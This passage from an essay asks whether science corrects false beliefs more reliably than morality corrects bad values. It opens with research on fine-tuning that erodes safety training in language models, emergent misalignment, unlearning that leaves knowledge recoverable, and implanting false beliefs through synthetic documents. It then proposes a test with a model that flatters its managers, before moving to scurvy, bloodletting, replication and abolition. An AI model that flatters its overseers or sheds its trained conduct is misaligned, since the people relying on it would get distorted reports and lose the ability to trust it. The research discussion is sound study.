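Pessimists can point out that developers usually teach good conduct late and with relatively little data, so by this account it should be the first thing a model loses. But Ji and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models to write favourable film reviews and then fine-tuned them on unfavourable ones. The weakness therefore seems to affect anything a model learns late from a few examples, not just moral values, so developers might overcome it by teaching good conduct earlier or more thoroughly. Pretrained behaviour isn't all bad either, since ordinary text contains plenty of kindness as well as cruelty.

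In the experiments by Ji and colleagues, models with more safety training lost its effects faster, but at OpenAI the model with more training in good conduct retained that conduct better. The results may differ because Ji and colleagues trained small models to imitate a few thousand answers, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that brief imitation may bring out a character only superficially, and that reinforcement learning can entrench it. They warn that reinforcement learning might entrench a bad character just as firmly.

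### Facts that return and falsehoods that stick

Developers sometimes want a model to forget things, such as how to make a biological weapon. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested three methods for doing this on facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of different historical events. After a method seemed to have worked, they retrained the model on four-fifths of the forgotten facts and tested it on the rest. If the method had really removed the facts, relearning that the World Health Organization began in 1948 would not help the model date other events.

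It did help, bringing the model's accuracy on the remaining facts back to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. Some of that accuracy came from guessing, since the questions were multiple choice, but most of the knowledge had evidently remained in the model. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that existing unlearning methods tend either to leave knowledge recoverable or to destroy much else along with it.

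Deeb and Roger got a different result for facts that a model had learned late. They fine-tuned a model on the birthdays of invented people and then tried to make it forget them. With two of the three unlearning methods, retraining restored accuracy to less than 35% of the original model's. This result comes from only one set of facts, but it suggests that knowledge from a short, late stage of training can be as fragile as good conduct learned in such a stage.

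Training can also give a model new false beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote tens of thousands of documents that treated a falsehood as true and fine-tuned a model on them. One falsehood was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The model used the higher figure when writing software for an oven and accounted for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. It usually kept such beliefs even when the researchers warned it that its training had included something false, or when another model argued against them for four turns. In a separate test, giving a model more time to reason made little difference.

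Models held less firmly to falsehoods that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the cube to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the mistake in a text that made the same claim, it did. The wrong law of gravity conflicts with far more of what the model knows than the wrong oven temperature does, which fits Bushnaq's example of the faulty logarithm. The experiments also show that a model can reason at length without correcting a plausible falsehood. A model that only talks about baking will never discover that its oven temperature is wrong, as a baker would after burning the first cake.

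Teaching a model one false fact can also affect its other knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models trained this way became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a river that doesn't exist. This resembles the way misconduct spreads in emergent misalignment. The models were small, with about eight billion parameters, and the damage didn't show up in standard tests of ability.

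### What would a fair comparison look like?

None of these studies compares knowledge and values under the same conditions. Deeb and Roger tried to remove facts that a model had probably met many times in pretraining. Betley and colleagues used examples of the opposite conduct to attack conduct that developers had added after pretraining. If the facts lasted longer, the reason could be that they were facts, that the model learned them earlier and more often, or that the attack on them was weaker.

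The results for invented birthdays and film reviews make the second explanation the most likely. Both facts and ways of behaving are harder to dislodge when a model learns them early and from many sources than when it learns them late from a few examples. Developers mostly teach good conduct late, so in current models it is probably more fragile than general knowledge. That difference would result from how developers train models, which they could change, and would not be evidence that reality has been correcting the models' beliefs.

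A fairer experiment would use facts about an imaginary country and rules of conduct that no existing text mentions, such as always telling a client who else has seen his file. Researchers would teach the model both at the same stage, with the same amount of text, until it had learned them equally well. They would then fine-tune it on equal numbers of examples that contradicted the facts or broke the rules, and give it new tasks that depended on both. They would test separately whether it could still state the rules and whether it followed them when nothing suggested that anyone would check. A copy of the model that had never been taught the facts or the rules would provide a baseline for both scores. Repeating the experiment with the teaching done earlier in training would show how much timing matters.

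Even this would test only how well knowledge and values resist outside pressure, not whether a model repairs them by itself. To test that, researchers could simulate a chemical plant like the one with the spoiled batches, give a model a wrong boiling point and a tendency to flatter its managers, and let it run the plant for a long time. The model would need working instruments and a lasting way to learn from its results, and nobody would grade it. If the argument about AI is right, the model should soon correct the boiling point but keep flattering its managers. If the flattery faded just as quickly, or if the batches kept spoiling, that would be evidence against the argument.

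## Has science corrected its errors better than morality has?

Nobody has yet run the chemical plant experiment, but historians know roughly how long some false beliefs and bad values lasted. If reality corrects beliefs more reliably than people correct values, scientific errors should have disappeared faster than moral ones, and fewer should have come back.

People making this comparison can easily assume the answer. Sailors who trust a doctor's wrong theory of scurvy fall ill whatever anyone later thinks. But people usually call an old value wrong because they now reject it. By that test, any society looking back will think it has improved, even if its values have become worse. Someone who accepts only physical tests will instead conclude that nobody has ever corrected a moral error.

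One way around the problem is to ask why people gave up a practice that hardly anybody now defends, such as slavery. We can then see whether they had learned something, whether someone forced them, and whether the change lasted. But a few famous cases can't show how often people correct scientific or moral errors, because we know only about the errors that somebody eventually noticed.

### How the navy lost the cure for scurvy

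Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C and kills patients who don't get fresh food. In 1747 the Scottish naval surgeon James Lind tried six remedies on twelve sick sailors, and the two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. He published the result in 1753, but the Royal Navy took another 42 years to adopt lemon juice. The James Lind Library, which documents the history of medical trials, considers much of the delay reasonable. Naval officials were receiving many suggestions about scurvy, and lemon juice was an old one. Lind had also recommended concentrating the juice by heating it, which destroys much of the vitamin, so people who tried the concentrate saw no benefit.

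In 1799 the navy ordered lemon juice for all its ships on foreign service. According to programmer Maciej Cegłowski's website Idle Words (2010), the naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 but only two between 1806 and 1810.

Then, in 1860, the navy began to replace Mediterranean lemons with limes from British plantations in the West Indies. People used "lemon" and "lime" loosely for any citrus fruit, and many thought that acid prevented scurvy, so the sourer limes looked like an improvement. Experiments in *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918) showed that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as potent as lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was useless.

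Few sailors got scurvy, because steamships had shortened most voyages. Scurvy takes four to eight months to develop on a poor diet, and crews usually reached fresh food sooner than that. Predictions based on the false belief that lime juice prevented scurvy therefore kept coming true for fifteen years.

In 1875 George Nares led two ships towards the North Pole. By the end of the first winter his men had severe scurvy, including some who had never missed a dose of lime juice. The crew of the *Investigator*, who had taken lemon juice to the Arctic in 1850, had stayed almost free of scurvy for two years. Doctors could have compared the two voyages and suspected the limes, but many began to doubt that any juice had ever worked. As Duhem pointed out, a failed prediction doesn't show which of the beliefs behind it is wrong.

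There was some evidence for the theory that tainted meat caused scurvy. On an expedition to Franz Josef Land in the 1890s, the men who ate fresh polar bear stayed well. Those who ate preserved meat got scurvy despite their daily lime juice, and two died. Fresh meat contains enough vitamin C to prevent the disease, but nobody yet knew that vitamins existed. Researchers had recently traced cholera and tuberculosis to bacteria, so tainted meat seemed a likely cause. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), an article in a medical journal, describes an experiment in which monkeys got sick from meat in a tin that had stood open for days, but not from meat in a fresh tin. The article warned that a few dozen tests couldn't settle the matter, but said they strongly supported the new theory.

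Robert Falcon Scott relied on that theory on his first Antarctic expedition, from 1901 to 1904. His medical staff inspected every tin, but his men still got scurvy. Fresh seal meat cured them. For a long sledge journey, however, Scott boiled the meat repeatedly to make it lighter, which destroyed its vitamin C, and all three men who went fell ill.

Researchers rediscovered the cure for scurvy partly by luck. In 1907 two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, fed guinea pigs on grain to study a different disease, and the animals developed scurvy. Guinea pigs, like people but unlike most animals, can't make their own vitamin C. Researchers could now use them to test individual foods within weeks, and in 1932 chemists identified the vitamin.

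Everyone involved wanted healthy sailors, and some sailors died because of the mistake. Even so, they lost a working cure for about fifty years, because the evidence came from rare and expensive voyages and fitted more than one theory.

### Counting the patients

Bloodletting lasted much longer. Doctors had bled patients since ancient times, and enough recovered that the treatment seemed to work. The James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy* describes how the Paris doctor François Broussais traced all fevers to inflamed organs and covered the skin above them with leeches. In 1833 alone, France imported 42 million leeches for medical use.

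Another Paris doctor, Pierre Louis, checked the treatment by counting. He picked 77 patients from his records who had been in perfect health before they caught the same well-defined form of pneumonia. Doctors had begun bleeding 41 of them in the first four days of the illness and the other 36 between days five and nine. Survivors in the early group recovered about three days sooner on average, but 44% of that group died, compared with 25% of the late group. Louis called this result "startling and apparently absurd".

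Louis's comparison of early and late bleeding was weaker evidence than it looks. The early group included more patients over fifty, and anyone first bled on day seven had already survived six days of pneumonia. Louis found no difference in the severity of the two groups' symptoms, but a gap in death rates this large would still arise by chance about 7% of the time. And since doctors had bled all 77 patients, he couldn't tell whether the patients would have done better without bleeding.

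A military surgeon, Alexander Lesassier Hamilton, had already reported a better comparison. *Alexander Lesassier Hamilton’s 1816 report of a controlled trial of bloodletting* (Milne and Chalmers, 2015) describes how three surgeons took turns admitting 366 sick soldiers, and only one of the three bled his patients. Hamilton reported 35 deaths among that surgeon's patients and six among the other two surgeons' patients. If his account is accurate, bleeding killed about one in four of the soldiers who were bled. But he published it in a Latin university thesis, and army surgeons continued to bleed their patients.

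Even Louis still recommended bloodletting for severe inflammation, and he thought the lancet worked better than leeches. His effect on other doctors is hard to assess, because Broussais's theory was already losing support when Louis's book came out. William Osler, perhaps the most respected physician of his day, still advised bleeding for some cases of pneumonia in his 1892 textbook. According to the publisher's description of *The Decline of Therapeutic Bloodletting and the Collapse of Traditional Medicine*, there was little argument against the practice before it ended. Counting gave critics evidence that no doctor could have gathered from one patient at a time, but doctors probably gave up bleeding mainly because new theories of disease left it without a purpose.

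Doctors still adopt treatments before anyone has tested them properly. In the 1980s, many gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in a randomised trial, 7.7% of the patients who took either of two such drugs died within about ten months, compared with 3.0% of those who took a placebo. In 2019, Diana Herrera-Perez and colleagues reviewed more than 3,000 randomised trials from three leading medical journals and found that 396 of them, about 13%, contradicted an established practice. This percentage doesn't measure how much of medicine is wrong, because many of the trials tested new treatments, and researchers may prefer to test old ones they already doubt. An individual doctor could not have found most of these errors from experience.

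### How much published research survives a second test?

In much of science, nobody falls ill when a published claim is wrong, so researchers have to look for mistakes. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies for *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, meaning one that would be unlikely if there were no real effect. Only 36% of the repeats did, and their effects were about half as large as the originals'.

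Biology has similar problems. The New York Times (2026) reports that fewer than half of 50 cancer experiments could be replicated, and The Scientist's *Brazilian scientists evaluate reproducibility in biomedical research* gives a replication rate of 15 to 45% for 47 biomedical experiments. In the largest project so far, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues repeated studies from 164 papers and confirmed 49% by the usual standard (*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026). Their estimate ranged from 29 to 75% across thirteen definitions of success.

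A failed repeat doesn't prove that the original claim was false. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) finds that one original study and one repeat often contain too little information to settle the question. When the same project analysed the two together, 59–81% of the pairs still pointed to a real effect, depending on the method.

Even honest researchers can publish many false claims if editors prefer positive results. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. If their studies detect half of the true ideas and give false positives for 5% of the others, they will produce 50 correct positive results and 45 wrong ones. If a journal prints only the positive results, almost half of what it publishes will be false.

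These errors also last. In 2021, Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy found that papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated. After a failure became public, only about 12% of the papers citing the original mentioned the failure. Villaseñor and Nax compared 31 replication projects in *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates* (2026) and found no overall improvement over time. The 164 papers dated from 2009 to 2018, so they may not reflect recent reforms. Journals now more often require authors to share their data, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

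Prominent scientists can delay change merely by their presence in a field. The physicist Max Planck remarked that new theories win because their opponents eventually die. In 2019, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues tested this idea using the early deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. After these deaths, the scientists' former collaborators published less in their fields, while people who had never worked with them published about 8% more. The newcomers' papers were also unusually likely to be highly cited. This shows that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the eminent scientists, but not that those scientists had been wrong.

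An engineer who uses a false formula will see her beam sag, but hardly anybody builds anything on a typical psychology finding. If anyone corrects the finding, it is other scientists, whose careers depend on editors, funders and senior colleagues. Much of scientific correction therefore also works through sanctions, and it has the same weaknesses as sanctions elsewhere.

### Why Britain abolished slavery

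Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed a law to free about 800,000 enslaved people in British colonies, mostly in the Caribbean. The government paid their owners £20 million, around 40% of its yearly spending, and gave the enslaved people nothing. Most of them had to keep working for their old owners without pay, as "apprentices", until 1838.

If slavery had stopped making money, its end would tell us little about moral change. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that West Indian plantations had been declining since American independence, and that British industrialists had come to prefer free trade to protected sugar. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the West Indies had a larger share of British trade just before 1807 than before the American war. Drescher persuaded most historians that slavery was still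 profitable. David Ryden has since pointed out that a glut of sugar had depressed prices by 1807, which weakened the planters politically.

Abolition was also expensive. Jamaica's sugar output fell by about half after emancipation, and Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years. But Britain spread that cost over millions of people, most of whom had never owned a slave. Unlike the planters, they could oppose slavery without giving up much.

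Enslaved people also made slavery dangerous. Those in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose up in 1791, defeated French and British armies, and founded Haiti in 1804. In December 1831, tens of thousands in Jamaica stopped work, and some burned plantations. The authorities executed more than 300 of them, and less than two years later Parliament passed the abolition law. These revolts resemble the unrest in Railton's account of moral progress. But planters had crushed many earlier revolts without any change in the law, so the one in Jamaica probably mattered partly because people in Britain were now ready to be shocked by the executions.

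Campaigners had been working against the slave trade since 1787. About 390,000 people signed petitions against it in 1792, and well over a million signed petitions against slavery in 1833. Part of the campaigners' work was correcting false beliefs. Defenders of the trade claimed that it trained sailors for the navy, so Thomas Clarkson collected crew lists and showed that it killed sailors at a far higher rate than other trades did. In his 1789 autobiography, Olaudah Equiano wrote that slavers had kidnapped him as a child, and he described the Atlantic crossing from below deck.

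In a 2014 lecture, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that slavery lasted partly because slaveholders had excluded their victims from the moral debate. Power tempts people to mistake what they want for what is right, and they need objections from those they harm to notice the mistake. An enslaved woman who complained risked a whipping, and in most British Caribbean colonies she couldn't testify in court against a white man. Petitions, memoirs and revolts forced people in Britain to hear enslaved people's side. The British already knew that whipping hurt, but now those who cared about cruelty found the suffering hard to ignore.

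Anderson also treats emancipation as an experiment. Defenders of slavery had predicted that freed people wouldn't work, but many freed people farmed their own land and worked for wages when the terms were fair. The result corrected a belief about their behavior, but it couldn't determine what counted as success. A planter who cared only about sugar could still call the experiment a failure because output fell.

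The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah noticed that people had usually known the arguments against a cruel practice long before it ended. In *The Honor Code* (2010) he argues that such practices often ended because people came to see them as dishonourable. British workers came to see slavery as an insult to people who worked with their hands, and many Britons thought it disgraced the nation. Chinese reformers complained that foot-binding made their country look ridiculous. Families joined societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In one rural district, Tinghsien, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 94% in 1899 to almost none in 1919.

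That change was faster than any in the history of scurvy, but it came from concern for reputation, which can spread a bad value as quickly as a good one. The same concern had kept foot-binding going for centuries, because families feared that nobody would marry a daughter with natural feet.

### Did people discover that slavery was wrong?

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks societies have corrected some of their moral errors. In a 2016 paper he pointed out that over the last few centuries, societies in many parts of the world have moved in the same liberal direction, by abolishing slavery, limiting torture and giving women the vote. Human biology hasn't changed enough in that time to explain this shift, and random cultural drift would have taken societies in different directions. His explanation is that some people see moral truths a little more clearly than their neighbours and gradually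 persuade them.

Agreement is good evidence when it comes from independent sources, like the separate detectors that exposed the fault in OPERA's clock. But societies copy, trade with and conquer one another. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize slave ships, and Brazil banned the slave trade within months. Countries that became richer may also have had less use for slaves, or more to gain from educated workers. Huemer's explanation could still be partly right, but the fact that societies changed in the same direction isn't strong evidence for it over these other explanations.

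In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people can extend their concern to outsiders when they feel safe from disease, violence and competition for resources, but that their concern narrows again when they feel threatened. A politician can exploit this by describing a minority as vermin. Some of the evidence comes from a kind of psychology research that has often failed to replicate. But their theory explains why educated societies have sometimes abandoned moral views they had held for generations, which is awkward for Huemer's theory.

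The philosopher Evan Williams argued in 2015 that we are probably committing some great wrong without knowing it. Nearly every past society did so, and its members were as confident as we are. There are also many ways to go wrong, such as in how we treat animals, prisoners, foreigners or future generations. If we had a 90% chance of being right about each of ten such questions, independently of the others, our chance of being right about all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

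A similar argument applies to science, since most old theories turned out to be false. But scientists often have some idea where their theories are weak. Astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury strayed from its predicted path when Einstein explained why. The main warning of an unrecognised moral wrong usually comes from its victims, and some victims can't speak or have nobody who will listen.

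### Forgetting a cure and restoring slavery

Science wasn't clearly faster at correcting its error in these cases. About half a century passed between Lind's trial and the navy's order of 1799, and 46 years between the start of the British campaign and the abolition law. Both errors were much older. The bishop Gregory of Nyssa had condemned slavery in the fourth century, and sailors had repeatedly discovered and forgotten that citrus fruit cures scurvy since at least 1497. Science was much faster once researchers had a quick test, as in the guinea pig experiments, and moral campaigns have had no comparable test.

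Scientific and moral progress have both gone backwards at times, but for different reasons. The navy lost its cure for scurvy by mistake, and once researchers had shown that lemons worked and preserved lime juice didn't, nobody had a reason to oppose the cure. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon brought it back in 1802 because he wanted the sugar islands' wealth. He knew what slavery was, so better evidence about it would probably not have stopped him. France didn't abolish it again until 1848. The founders of Georgia, then a British colony, banned slavery in 1735, but settlers who wanted slaves got the ban lifted about fifteen years later. During the Second World War, Nazi Germany forced millions of foreigners to work in its factories and on its farms.

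Both science and morality have relied on institutions to correct their errors, but the institutions that protect moral progress need more continuous support. Once a trial shows that a treatment kills patients, a doctor in any country can use the result, even if he is motivated only by money. A law against slavery protects people only while somebody enforces it. After the American Civil War, federal troops helped to protect the votes of Black men in the South. After the last of those troops ended that work in 1877, southern states took the vote away from most Black citizens, and legal segregation lasted until the 1960s.
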